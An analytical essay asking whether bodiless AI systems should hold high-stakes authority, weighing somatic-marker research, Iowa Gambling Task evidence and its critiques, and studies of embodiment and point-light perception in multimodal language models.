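# Whether AI systems without bodies should hold high-stakes authority

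## The argument and the terms it uses

Armies, hospitals, courts and government offices use artificial intelligence to help make decisions, some of which are very hard to undo. Researchers who study automation have long asked how much power to give machines. Some neuroscientists and policy writers have taken up a newer argument, which starts from the human body. People who make grave decisions get tired, feel afraid and have hunches they can't explain, and on this view those reactions catch mistakes. An AI system has none of these reactions, so they argue that giving it the power to decide removes a layer of error correction.

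Whether that is right depends on what error correction involves, and a very simple machine shows most of it.

### The thermostat

A feedback loop measures the result of an action, compares it with a target and adjusts the next action. A household thermostat is the usual example. Someone sets it to 20°C, which is the set point, the target value that the loop maintains. A sensor reads the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the set point. If the room is at 18°C, the furnace comes on, and when the reading reaches 20°C, it goes off. Engineers call these steps sensing, computation and actuation, the terms used in FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a companion page to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on control. If any step is missing, the loop is open. A boiler on a timer is an open loop because it doesn't measure the temperature, so it runs even when the house is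 already hot.

Suppose the sensor reads three degrees too high. The furnace runs until the sensor shows 20 and then stops, with the room at 17. Every part after the sensor is working properly. The comparison comes out at zero, so nothing in the loop will ever fix the error, however long it runs. Somebody has to bring in a second thermometer, or notice that they are shivering. (The shivering is roughly what the argument about bodies has in mind: a second sensor that people carry around with them, independent of the instruments.)

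Suppose the sensor is repaired but now shows the temperature from fifteen minutes ago. The room starts at 17 degrees, gains a degree every five minutes with the furnace on, and loses a degree every five minutes with it off. It reaches 20 at minute 15, but the sensor doesn't show 20 until minute 30, when the room is at 23. The furnace then turns off and the room cools past 20 at minute 45, but the sensor doesn't show that until minute 60, when the room is back at 17. The temperature will swing between 17 and 23 for as long as the system runs. If the delay is doubled, it will swing between 14 and 26.

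The systems analyst Donella Meadows, in *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), described experiencing this in a London hotel, where the shower took at least a minute to respond to the tap. Her more important point for grave decisions is that delay produces overshoot and then collapse where damage past some threshold is irreversible. If the room holds a medicine that spoils at 25 degrees, the half-hour delay ruins it on the first swing, even though the temperature averages 20.

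### Loops inside the body

Living bodies contain many such loops. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps internal variables, such as temperature, within survivable limits. *Homeostasis as the Mechanism of Evolution* lists the parts it needs, which are the same as the thermostat's: a sensor, an effector that can change the condition, and negative feedback between them, meaning that the correction opposes the error. But body temperature is not controlled by one unified system like a thermostat, as the title of Luca Imeri's *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* (2017) indicates. Imeri, a physiologist, recalls having thought that body temperature was very easy to teach, as a set point in the brain with sensors sending signals to it.

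Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, hunger or fatigue. Signals travel in both directions between the organs and the brain, according to *The Coding Logic of Interoception*. The argument relies mostly on the work of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. In a September 2026 Nautilus interview, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?*, he said that some signals reach the brain through the spinal cord and others through the vagus nerve, which connects the heart, lungs and gut with the brainstem.

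Damasio uses this anatomy to argue that consciousness requires a body. Who should hold authority is a separate question, because a thermostat can correct the temperature without feeling anything, and a conscious official can still approve a disastrous decision.

The word "embodiment" also covers two things, which Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*. External embodiment is a system's ability to sense and act on its surroundings and respond to the results. Internal embodiment is a system's continuous monitoring and regulation of its internal state. A warehouse robot that steers around boxes has external embodiment. If it also tracks its battery charge and the heat of its motors, and slows down to protect them, it has at least the beginnings of internal embodiment.

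### Who decides

A high-stakes decision is one whose errors can kill, ruin or imprison people, or do large-scale harm that is hard to undo. The US government uses a broader category, "high-impact AI". The White House budget office's guidance of April 2025, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with "legal, material, binding, or significant effect". That can include rejecting a job application, which rarely does such severe harm.

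Authority is the power to make a decision that takes effect unless someone else stops or reverses it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remote-controlled undersea work, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) treats it as the first in a line of scales leading to those used for AI today. In the version on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety site, the computer recommends one way to do the task at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object and goes ahead unless they do. If the human does nothing, the computer acts at level 6 but not at level 5, so strictly speaking it holds authority only from level 6 up.

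For most purposes three arrangements are enough:

- The system *advises*. A person makes the decision and can use the output or ignore it.
- The system *decides subject to approval*. It settles on an action, and a person has to sign off before anything happens.
- The system *decides alone*. Its decision takes effect without a signature, even if somebody is watching.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) covers the same range for AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. At the top of the scale, the human is an "observer" who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so a very able agent may still have to ask before every step. Even if AI systems do lack something important,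 that alone doesn't determine how much authority they end up with, because people choose how much to give them.

Requiring a person's approval is hard to classify, because if the approver clicks yes to everything, the system effectively has the authority. Feng and colleagues worry about such "meaningless rubber stamping" and note that an agent which needs only a simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs none. The US Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, generally does not treat an AI output as the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result, so a click alone would not qualify.

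### The premises

Laura MacCleery, who works on policy at the civil rights organisation UnidosUS, made the policy version of the argument in an April 2026 essay, *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People*. She begins with the missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which she blames on stale data and gutted safeguards. She then discusses Damasio's patients, who could still analyse and weigh evidence after brain injuries but could no longer make good decisions. On Damasio's account, they had lost the use of somatic markers, bodily signals learned from past outcomes that mark an option as good or bad. Machines have no such signals and also lack what Damasio calls "a bit of vulnerability". MacCleery thinks this difference should matter "in the kill chain, or emergency room".

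She doesn't write the argument out in steps. It has roughly four:

1. **Correction.** Bodily feedback corrects some of the errors that people would otherwise make in high-stakes decisions.
2. **Absence.** AI systems lack bodily feedback.
3. **No substitute.** Nothing else in the arrangement, inside the AI system or around it, does the same work.
4. **Loss.** So moving authority from a person to an AI system removes error correction.

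It is easy to skate over No Substitute, but the argument fails without it. Aircraft have no feathers and fly perfectly well.

MacCleery herself gives a reason to doubt No Substitute as a general claim. She describes the capacity to anticipate harm as "an institutional capability" as well as a mechanism in the brain. Felt judgment, she writes, develops inside communities of practice, groups of professionals who do the same work and hold each other to shared standards. One of her examples is the Pentagon team that kept no-strike lists and verified targets before the department cut it by 90 percent. If such a team can catch an out-of-date database entry, then some correction happens outside the body of whoever gives the order. MacCleery could reply that the team worked because its members had bodies. But her main complaint is that human review needs time, authority and a culture that rewards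 catching errors, and that governments and companies have mostly not provided them. Meadows noticed the same habit in systems generally. People remove emergency loops because the loops look expensive and rarely operate, and nothing bad happens in the short term.

Loss also doesn't establish the conclusion people usually want, that AI systems should not hold high-stakes authority. Removing a layer of correction can still reduce total errors if the new decision-maker makes fewer to begin with, or if the old layer was producing errors of its own. M. J. Crockett's December 2026 essay, *What AI Can’t Know*, argues that ethical wisdom is embodied but fairly presents the opposing appeal, that humans are "forgetful, rash, and craven to our fears and desires", while AI systems have no flesh to tempt them.

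### What a body might supply

"Bodily feedback" covers at least three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A body may supply information about the world. MacCleery mentions a juror's gut feeling that a witness is lying, and the conviction a doctor may have before naming a diagnosis. If these feelings are reliable, they provide information about the witness and the patient, as another sensor in the room would for the thermostat.

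A body also regulates the decision-maker's own state. Fatigue signals a surgeon's condition, much as a low-battery light signals a thermostat's. In the UCLA Health press release *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, Akila Kadambi calls the body "a kind of built-in safety system" that registers when a person is uncertain or depleted.

A body also gives its owner something to lose. Kadambi's co-author Marco Iacoboni says in the same release that without internal costs, an AI system "has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors". *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) goes further, proposing that robust alignment, meaning an AI system's dependable pursuit of what people want from it, might only emerge from something that experiences the conditions of embodiment, including death.

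A judge is physically in the courtroom for the whole trial, but the sentence she gives has almost no consequences for her. She may have a useful hunch about a witness, and when she is tired by late afternoon, she may notice and adjourn. But she doesn't go to prison if the sentence is wrong, and she may hear about a wrongful conviction ten years later or not at all.

The personal consequences of a decision can also come from outside the body, through rules. Meadows imagined one rule that would store a nuclear plant's waste on the lawn of the official who approved the plant, and another that would make any town piping water from a river draw it downstream of its own wastewater outflow. These rules would work only because the official has to live there and the townspeople have to drink the water.

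### What would count as evidence

People whose bodily signals are damaged or dulled, but whose reasoning is otherwise intact, provide a test of Correction. If they make worse decisions in real high-stakes work as well as in laboratory games, that supports the premise. Evidence that people decide just as well without the signals, or that fear and fatigue cause as many grave errors as they prevent, would count against it. The answer could easily differ between the three supplies. For example, a hunch might be poor evidence about a witness even if tiredness is a good reason to adjourn.

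The premise that AI systems lack anything bodily is trivially true if "bodily" means flesh. The version worth testing is that they lack a persistent variable that tracks their own uncertainty or condition and affects what they do next. A system that reliably slows down, asks for help or stops when such a variable changes would count against the premise, while one whose stated confidence has no bearing on its later behaviour would count for it. The researchers in the UCLA Health release are among those pressing the premise hardest, and they too treat it as a matter of function. They want internal signals for things like uncertainty and processing load, but don't require them to copy human biology.

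No Substitute depends on how well other safeguards, such as human overseers, testing, independent sensors, appeals and legal liability, have caught errors. It is weaker if they have caught, in time, the sort of mistake that a human decision-maker's unease would have caught, and stronger if overseers have approved wrong recommendations or corrections have come after the harm. Meadows has two suggestive examples. In one, which she passes on as a story, identical houses used 30 percent less electricity when the meter was in the front hall instead of the basement. In the other, US factories had to start publishing their emissions of hazardous air pollutants in 1986, with no fines attached, and by 1990 emissions had dropped 40 percent. In both cases, people changed what they did because information was put where it would be seen. But the householders had bills to pay and the companies had reputations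 to protect, so neither example shows that information would be enough for a decision-maker with nothing at stake.

Testing the claim about loss, and the policy conclusion people draw from it, requires comparing people and AI systems on the same kind of decision and counting the errors that got past every check. The comparison also has to include how bad the worst errors were, because an average can hide them, just as an average temperature can hide a brief change that ruins a medicine. An AI system could make fewer mistakes than a person and still be the worse choice if nobody was in a position to notice the mistakes it did make.

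## How bodily signals steer human decisions

The best-known evidence for Correction, the premise that bodily feedback catches errors people would otherwise make, began with a patient known as E.V.R. He lost his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets, to a brain tumour, but kept his intellect. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reported that he got a perfect score on a card-sorting test, had an intact memory, and could solve social problems and ethical dilemmas about as well as healthy people when someone described them to him. But in his own life he often decided against his interests, and he couldn't learn from his mistakes.

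Such patients also showed and felt less emotion than one would expect, Damasio (1996) reports in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*. They had no problem with knowledge, language, memory or attention that could account for their choices, so he reasoned that their reduced emotion played an important part. He proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain how it did so.

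### From a bad outcome to a warning

Suppose a loan officer lends to a charming builder with vague accounts, and the builder defaults. The news makes her heart race and her stomach tighten. Her ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores only the link between that kind of applicant and that bodily state, while other regions store the facts and produce the emotion.

A year later, another charming applicant comes in with vague accounts. The lender remembers the relevant facts, and at almost the same moment the link reactivates the old emotion, partly through the amygdala, a deep brain structure that can set off changes in the heart, gut and hormones. Her stomach tightens again. Her brain registers this as she considers approving the loan, and the feeling marks that option as bad. The feeling works as an alarm if she notices it, but even if she doesn't, it can still shift her attention and make her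 less inclined to say yes.

Damasio thinks the feeling aids reasoning rather than replacing it. A person with many options, each with several possible outcomes, can't work through them all, so the markers let her reject some early and analyse the rest. Without markers, he argues, the options look nearly equal, and people choose slowly and badly, or at random. This account fits E.V.R.'s case fairly well.

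The sequence is a feedback loop in which the result of one loan adjusts the officer's decision on the next. But it can't guide the decision on the first loan, and it works only if the officer learns the result.

### The as-if loop

In what Damasio calls the "as if" body loop, the brain responds as if a person's stomach had tightened, even though it hasn't. The brain sends the signal straight to the regions that normally register the body's state, and these take on the pattern that real tightening would have produced. *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review by Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), compares this with how the brain controls movement by predicting what the limbs will do before any signal comes back from them.

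A thermostat could do something similar by estimating the room's temperature from how long the furnace has been running. The estimate would be quick and usually about right, but it wouldn't be a second measurement.

Damasio thinks the loop through the real body came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but that the as-if loop, in which the brain simulates the body's response, has since superseded it and may now operate more often. This matters a great deal for the argument about AI, although he was writing about brain-damaged patients. If many good decisions rely on a simulated gut feeling, then a stored prediction of how bad an option would be helps people choose. They may have needed a body to acquire that prediction, but they don't consult their bodies when they use it.

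### The card game

E.V.R. and patients like him passed the usual laboratory tests, so Damasio's team at the University of Iowa designed one to detect their problem. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards. She turns over one card at a time from any deck and tries to make as much money as she can. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The experimenters don't tell her that the game ends after 100 cards, or that they have fixed the decks as follows.

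| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in every ten cards | Won per ten | Lost per ten | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, from $25 to $75 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

A player who drew all 100 cards from decks A and B would lose $2,500, more than the loan, while one who drew only from C and D would gain $2,500. Players can't easily work this out as they go. Bechara and colleagues asked healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they couldn't give net figures for each deck.

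The 1994 study compared 44 healthy adults with six patients who had ventromedial damage, and plotted E.V.R.'s results separately. Both groups tried all four decks. The healthy players favoured A and B for a while and then moved to C and D, but the patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain played like the healthy group, so brain injury in general wasn't the cause. E.V.R. took the test four times, the last time six months after the third, and never improved.

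After a big penalty, the patients avoided the deck for a few cards, as anyone would, but then returned to it. In a later version, the Iowa team reversed the payoffs, so that the good decks had heavy immediate penalties and even larger delayed rewards. The patients did badly at that too, so they were probably not just greedy or indifferent to punishment. The team concluded that they were insensitive to future consequences, whether good or bad.

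To find out whether the body was involved in these decision problems, Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1996), in *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, measured skin conductance in seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game. Emotional arousal makes people sweat, and sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, so skin conductance gives a rough measure of arousal. Both groups responded after they won or lost. After a while the healthy players also began to respond *before* they picked a card, and more strongly before picking from the bad decks. The patients never developed this anticipatory response.

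In a 1997 follow-up, the team interrupted ten healthy players and six patients every ten cards to ask what they thought was happening in the game. The healthy players started sweating before risky choices, and choosing better, before they could explain why. About 30 percent of the healthy players never worked the game out but still played normally. Half of the patients did work it out but kept losing, which suggests that knowing which decks are bad isn't enough to avoid them.

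### What the sweat means

The anticipatory response is the main evidence that a bodily signal steered the healthy players' choices. Dunn and colleagues doubt, for several reasons, that it affected those choices at all.

Healthy players knew more than the Iowa interviews suggested. Maia and McClelland asked 20 players detailed questions after every 20 cards, whereas the Iowa team had asked broad ones. Players who chose well could nearly always give a reasonably accurate account of the decks, and their knowledge was more reliable than their choices. The sweat might then result from knowing that a deck is dangerous and have no effect on the choice. The Iowa team replied that their hypothesis had never required the signals to be unconscious, only emotional. Dunn and colleagues regard this as a retreat, and it makes the theory much harder to distinguish from the ordinary idea that people avoid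 what they expect to hurt them.

It is also unclear whether players sweat before choosing from the bad decks because those decks are bad or just because they involve larger sums. In the original game, the bad decks had both the larger wins and the larger penalties. Tomb and colleagues gave these to the good decks instead. Players still preferred the good decks, but now they sweated more before choosing from them. Damasio replied that somatic markers can flag good options as well as bad ones. If so, a player can't tell from the strength of the response alone whether to take the card.

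Skin conductance also changes slowly, so the response may come too late to guide a choice. In rhesus monkeys doing a similar but simpler task, it came after the animal had chosen, while it was waiting for its reward. Some people also learn the card game without the signal. Crone and colleagues divided 96 students into good, moderate and poor players of a modified version. Only the good players had a stronger skin conductance response before bad choices, but the moderate players had also learned to pick the better decks.

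Later work supports the effect but suggests it is small. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies of healthy people. Across the 15 that could be combined, people with stronger anticipatory responses tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the differences between players. The hypothesis depends more directly on whether people sweat more before bad decks than before good ones, and across eight studies that effect was only 0.10. The two studies that found a large effect had 12 participants each, while the biggest had 445 and found 0.09. The review also found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished, so the true effect may be even smaller.

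*Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports two more recent experiments that measured skin responses after the outcome. In one, losses produced a larger response than gains, as the hypothesis predicts, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for how far into the game the players were. In the other, gains produced the larger response.

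### Playing without the body's signals

All of this is correlation. A better test is to find people whose brains no longer get the signals and see how they play.

Pure autonomic failure destroys the nerves that control automatic functions such as heart rate and sweating, so the body stops producing those responses and the brain has nothing to sense. In *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback*, Heims and colleagues (2004) gave people with this disease the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game, along with tests of recognising facial expressions, working out what other people are thinking, and social understanding. The patients did as well as healthy people on all of them. According to Dunn and colleagues, the six patients who played the card game chose the good decks *more* often than the comparison group. A study of only six patients could easily miss a small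 deficit, but it would be odd for a real deficit to show up as an advantage.

The patients did do worse on one test, which asked them to attribute emotions to people. Heims and colleagues suggest that this test may depend more on what a person feels, but say the result needs confirming. They also point out that the disease starts in middle age, after decades of normal bodily reactions. An as-if loop might have continued working after the disease began.

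That explanation is plausible for tasks such as recognising a frightened face, which the patients had been doing all their lives. It is less plausible for the card game, because they had no prior feelings about the decks and had to learn which were bad while their hearts and sweat glands were barely responding. If the as-if loop made this learning possible, then an adult brain can attach *new* warnings to new options without autonomic feedback. Scans of 15 people with the disease also showed less grey matter in the insula and anterior cingulate, which represent the state of the body and which the as-if loop ought to need, so the simulation probably wasn't fully intact either.

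Spinal injuries block a different route from the body to the brain. In *Decision making in patients with spinal cord damage*, North and O'Carroll (2001) tested people with complete tetraplegia from an injury at the sixth vertebra of the neck. They expected the patients to take more risks in a card game than a healthy comparison group, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in which cards they picked or how much they won. However, the vagus nerve doesn't run through the spinal cord, and hormones travel in the blood, so many bodily signals could still have reached the patients' brains.

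The remaining results are weaker. Twenty people with peripheral neuropathy, which reduces the signals travelling from the body to the brain, played slightly worse than healthy people, but as of 2006 the Iowa team had published this only in conference abstracts. Another research team tested epilepsy patients with implants that stimulate the vagus nerve. As the game went on, the patients moved towards the good decks when the stimulator was secretly on and away from them when it was off, but overall they did equally well either way.

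Each of these studies closes off only one route from the body, so a defender of the theory can always say that the important signal took another, or that the brain simulated it through the as-if loop. Dunn and colleagues complain that this makes the theory close to untestable, since nobody could block every route and the simulation as well. Critics of the theory face the same problem, because these studies can't show that bodily feedback is useless. They do show that people can lose a large part of it and still learn a fairly difficult task at a normal rate.

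### Learning judgment and using it

A body may matter most early in life. On this view, children need real fear and pain to build up a store of warnings, which they can then rely on as adults. Damasio's remark that the bodily loop comes first in each person's development fits this view.

The nearest evidence comes from two young adults who suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. A vehicle ran over one, and surgeons removed a tumour from the other. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who turned out well, and both had normal basic mental abilities. As adults they lied, stole, couldn't keep a job and showed no guilt. They also lost at the card game and had no anticipatory skin responses.

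The behavior described so far is a more severe version of E.V.R.'s. But E.V.R. could still say what a person ought to do, and these two patients couldn't. They reasoned about moral dilemmas at the level of a ten-year-old, mostly in terms of how to avoid punishment. Someone who loses the ventromedial region as an adult still knows the rules but fails to act on them, while someone who loses it in infancy may never properly learn them.

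Both of these people had working bodies, and their skin responded normally to a sudden loud noise, but their brains had lost the tissue that links situations with emotions. The cases therefore show, as far as two cases can, that a child needs to learn from emotional consequences to develop judgment. They don't show that those consequences have to pass through the heart and gut, or that judgment has to develop in a body. Testing this would require people with an intact prefrontal cortex who lost bodily feedback in infancy, so the adults with autonomic failure or spinal injuries can't settle the question.

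### Whether the gut knows anything the brain doesn't

Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist with a rival theory of emotion, thinks it makes little sense for the brain to route these signals through the body. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala work out how rewarding or threatening something is. The orbitofrontal cortex lies just above the eyes and overlaps with the region E.V.R. lost. Once the brain has the answer, he argues, sending it to the gut, waiting for the gut to change, and then trying to measure the change would be inefficient and add noise.

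Bodily signals are a rather coarse guide to emotion. Heart rate, breathing, sweat and hormones can roughly distinguish anger from fear, but not much more. In experiments, injecting people with adrenaline can change how strongly they feel an emotion, but the situation determines which emotion they feel.

The loan officer's stomach tightens because her brain has already matched this applicant with the last one, so the tightening gives her no information about him that her brain hasn't already picked up. It might still be useful, because it can make her stop and attend to a match she would otherwise have passed over. But the previous section compared a gut feeling about a witness or a patient to another sensor in the room. On this account that comparison fails, because the feeling carries no independent information.

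Fatigue is different because it is a real condition that the brain has to detect. A surgeon's brain doesn't first judge that she is short of sleep and then make her body tired. The same is true of hunger, illness and pain, so neither the card game nor Rolls's objection counts against bodily signals of this kind.

Rolls overstates his case in places. He calls the evidence against bodily theories "rather overwhelming", but he also reports that patients with more damage to the somatosensory cortex, where the brain registers the body, have more impaired emotions. He suspects that the damage cut connections to the neighboring orbitofrontal cortex. That may be right, but a defender of the as-if loop would predict the same pattern. Rolls agrees with Damasio that emotion can guide a choice when there are too many factors to reason through, but they disagree about whether that guidance comes through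 the body.

If it doesn't, something else has to explain why E.V.R. lost money. One possible explanation is that the bad decks, A and B, look best at the start of the game, because they pay twice as much and the big penalties haven't arrived yet. To do well, a player has to revise that early impression. Rolls attributes this kind of quick revision to the orbitofrontal cortex. A patient who had lost that region would keep favoring A and B, regardless of his sweat response. Dunn and colleagues describe a patient, R.M.B., with damage in the same part of the brain, who reacted normally to emotional pictures and still lost at the card game.

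This account reasonably explains most of the evidence, but not all of it, because E.V.R. had no trouble with the card-sorting test, in which the rule changes without warning and the player has to adapt. The account requires only a stored estimate of how good each option is, which the player updates after each result, without any further role for the body. People need some such signal, and those who lose it manage their lives badly. The case that the signal has to come from a living body is much weaker, and at present it rests mainly on the untested possibility that children can't acquire it any other way.

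### Traders and judges

A card game with play money is very different from deciding a court case, although the play money itself may not matter much, since players behave similarly with real cash. Around a fifth of healthy adults do badly at the game, and presumably most of them still manage their lives reasonably well. Evidence from real work would be more useful, but there is little of it.

The best-known study suggesting that bodily signals help people make decisions is *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, by Kandasamy and colleagues (2016). It found that 18 traders sensed their own heartbeats more accurately than a comparison group who didn't trade. Among the traders, those with higher scores made more money and had lasted longer in the business. The result is appealing because traders make fast decisions under uncertainty and soon learn whether they were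 right. But 18 people is a very small sample, and a single round of testing can't show whether bodily awareness makes people better traders or whether years of trading, calm, or general attentiveness produce both the awareness and the success.

Studies of how bodily signals affect decisions often ask people to count their heartbeats without taking their pulse, but it isn't certain that this measures how well they sense their heartbeat. Pollatos, Mönkemöller and colleagues (2023) used the method with more than 1,400 primary school children in *Interoceptive accuracy is associated with benefits in decision making in children*. Each child's score was 1 minus the size of the error as a share of the true number of beats, and the median score was 0.59. A child whose heart beats 30 times in 20 seconds could count the seconds instead, report 20 beats and score 0.67, which is above the median, without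 feeling any heartbeats.

The children also played a version of the card game in which they collected apples for a hungry donkey. The better heartbeat counters chose no better than the others in the first round of testing, but they did choose better in the second, about a year later. However, children's heartbeat scores in the first round didn't predict how well they chose in the second, which the scores should have done if sensing the body gradually improves judgment.

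The adult studies that Pollatos and colleagues review suggest that sensing one's body accurately can help or hurt decisions. In one study, people who sensed their heartbeats accurately chose well when their bodily signals favoured the good options and badly when the signals favoured the bad ones. In another, accuracy was associated with better decisions in healthy people and worse decisions in patients with panic disorder. Feelings unrelated to a decision can also affect it. In one of the experiments that Simonovic and colleagues reviewed, players had to hold emotional words in mind during a card game, and negative words made their choices worse although the words had nothing to do with the cards. Similarly, a loan officer whose stomach tightens can't tell from the sensation alone whether the cause is the applicant or something they ate.

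The most famous example of the body interfering with decisions comes from judges. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger and colleagues looked at 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 percent of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 percent after a food break. Many people have taken this to mean that the rulings depended on the judges' blood sugar.

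An effect that large should have aroused suspicion. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the cases weren't heard in random order. Prisoners without lawyers, who tend to lose, usually came last before a break. Andreas Glöckner's 2016 reanalysis, *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, added another explanation. Rulings in a prisoner's favour take longer, so if a judge postpones cases that look long until after the break, the short cases heard before it will mostly be refusals. Glöckner's simulations produced a substantial drop in favourable rulings this way, without assuming any effect of hunger. Fatigue may well have had some effect on these judges, but the study is poor evidence for how much.

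Even if the original interpretation were right, it would pose a problem for both sides. Tired judges would be making worse decisions, which counts against judges having bodies. They would also be getting an accurate signal that they were tired but continuing to work anyway, and such a signal is useful only if someone acts on it.

### Rare disasters

The card game also produced a result in healthy players that bears on high-stakes decisions. Decks A and B are equally bad over ten cards, but A has five penalties and B has only one. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite a review in which participants in 13 of 17 studies chose deck B as often as deck D, the good deck with equally rare penalties. People seem to be put off much more by the frequency of penalties than by their size. The paper also describes a model in which the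 player stays with a deck after a win and leaves it after a loss. This model fitted players' choices better than one in which they gradually learned what each deck was worth.

Deck B resembles many grave decisions. About nine draws in ten are pleasant, but the remaining one loses more than the others gained. The errors people worry about with weapons or power stations are rarer than one in ten. If one card in a thousand, at random, were catastrophic, someone who drew 200 cards would have about an 82 percent chance of never seeing one. Anything her body had learned about the deck would then come from 200 pleasant draws.

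Other decision-makers, like the loan officer, can learn only from outcomes they hear about. An emergency doctor treats hundreds of patients with chest pain over time, and often knows by the end of each shift which of that day's patients were in danger. A trader finds out sooner. A judge who wrongly refuses parole will probably never find out, because the prisoner stays in prison and has no chance to prove her wrong. No living commander has experienced the results of ordering a nuclear strike, so any dread a commander feels must come from imagination and training.

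Correction is therefore most plausible for decisions that people make often and get quick feedback on, and even there the measured effects are modest. Of MacCleery's two settings, the emergency room fits this description better than the kill chain. A doctor's unease about a patient may well reflect a lot of relevant experience. An officer who approves a missile strike based on an old database entry has probably approved others that seemed to go well, and has seldom seen what was hit in the ones that went badly.

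## What current AI systems have in place of bodily feedback

An AI system has no body, so it cannot feel its stomach tighten when it reads a patient's chart. The Absence premise is worth testing only as the functional claim that such systems lack a lasting signal that reflects their own uncertainty or condition and affects what they do.

Kadambi and four colleagues, including Damasio, give the fullest defence of that claim in a paper posted as a preprint in 2025 and published in the journal *Neuron* in 2026. The paper is about multimodal large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can also take in images or sound. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on such models.

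### The missing loop

In a typical model of this kind, an encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, an interface converts these into a form the language model can use, and the language model produces words. Information moves through these steps in one direction. Kadambi and colleagues compare this arrangement to a sandwich, with thinking between perception and action.

Brain regions such as the insula send signals to the body to keep it stable and also connect with regions that plan movement. The brain predicts what a movement will feel like because waiting for signals from the nerves would take too long. Kadambi and colleagues argue that language models have nothing comparable. No part of the model monitors the state of the rest, and the model doesn't have to keep anything within limits to keep running.

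The one-way description is roughly right for a single word but misleading for a whole answer. A language model writes a word, adds it to its input and runs again, so the end of a long answer can correct the beginning. Kadambi and colleagues discuss models that reason at length before answering. They accept that self-criticism is useful, but object that a model can criticise its last answer using only the text of that answer, without estimating its own state. The distinction is fair, but it matters less for error correction than they suggest. An accountant who rereads her sums also works from her output and still finds mistakes.

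The preprint claims that models with internal variables to protect may be more cooperative and less likely to be harmfully indifferent to people. It cites simulated agents, not language models, that helped each other only when their internal states were linked, and small studies in which neural networks became more efficient when they had to predict their own internal activity. Neither result shows that a language model would become safer. The preprint mostly says "may", but in the UCLA Health release Iacoboni states without qualification that the lack of a persistent internal state is a safety limitation.

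The paper also proposes tests. In one, a model would have to maintain an energy level or temperature, and would sometimes have to rest or find food when its assigned task required something else. In another, several agents would affect one another's internal states, and researchers would see whether they helped an agent in distress. Other tests would examine whether a model can monitor itself rather than just play a character on request. The paper reports no results from these tests. Its own demonstration is much narrower and uses a few pictures of dots.

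### Dots that people see as a body

A point-light display shows a human body as about a dozen dots placed at the joints. People recognize it as a person almost at once. Gemini 2.0 described one such picture as a constellation, but two other versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Pro, did much better in the same figure of the paper. When the picture was rotated by 20 degrees, 2.0 Flash, the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o all failed. These results are as of October 2025.

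The UCLA Health release attributes the failures to the lack of a body, because human perception draws on a lifetime of moving around. But the release also mentions that newborns, who lack a lifetime of experience, can recognise these displays. A defender could answer that babies move a good deal in the womb. The improvement between versions of Gemini is a bigger problem for this explanation, since no version had a body. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better architectures to fix such failures. If they are right, the failures are poor evidence that a system needs a body to recognise one.

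Four of the same researchers ran a larger test, described in *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025). They used recordings of 228 actions, 158 by one person and 70 by two people interacting. Six models chose a description of each clip from three options and also described it in their own words. Their scores, averaged over both tasks, ranged from 34 to 40 percent on single figures and from 29 to 50 percent on pairs, while two human raters scored about 93 percent. The paper reports that every model beat chance, which is 33 percent on the multiple-choice questions, but its results show that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29 and 31 percent on those questions for single figures.

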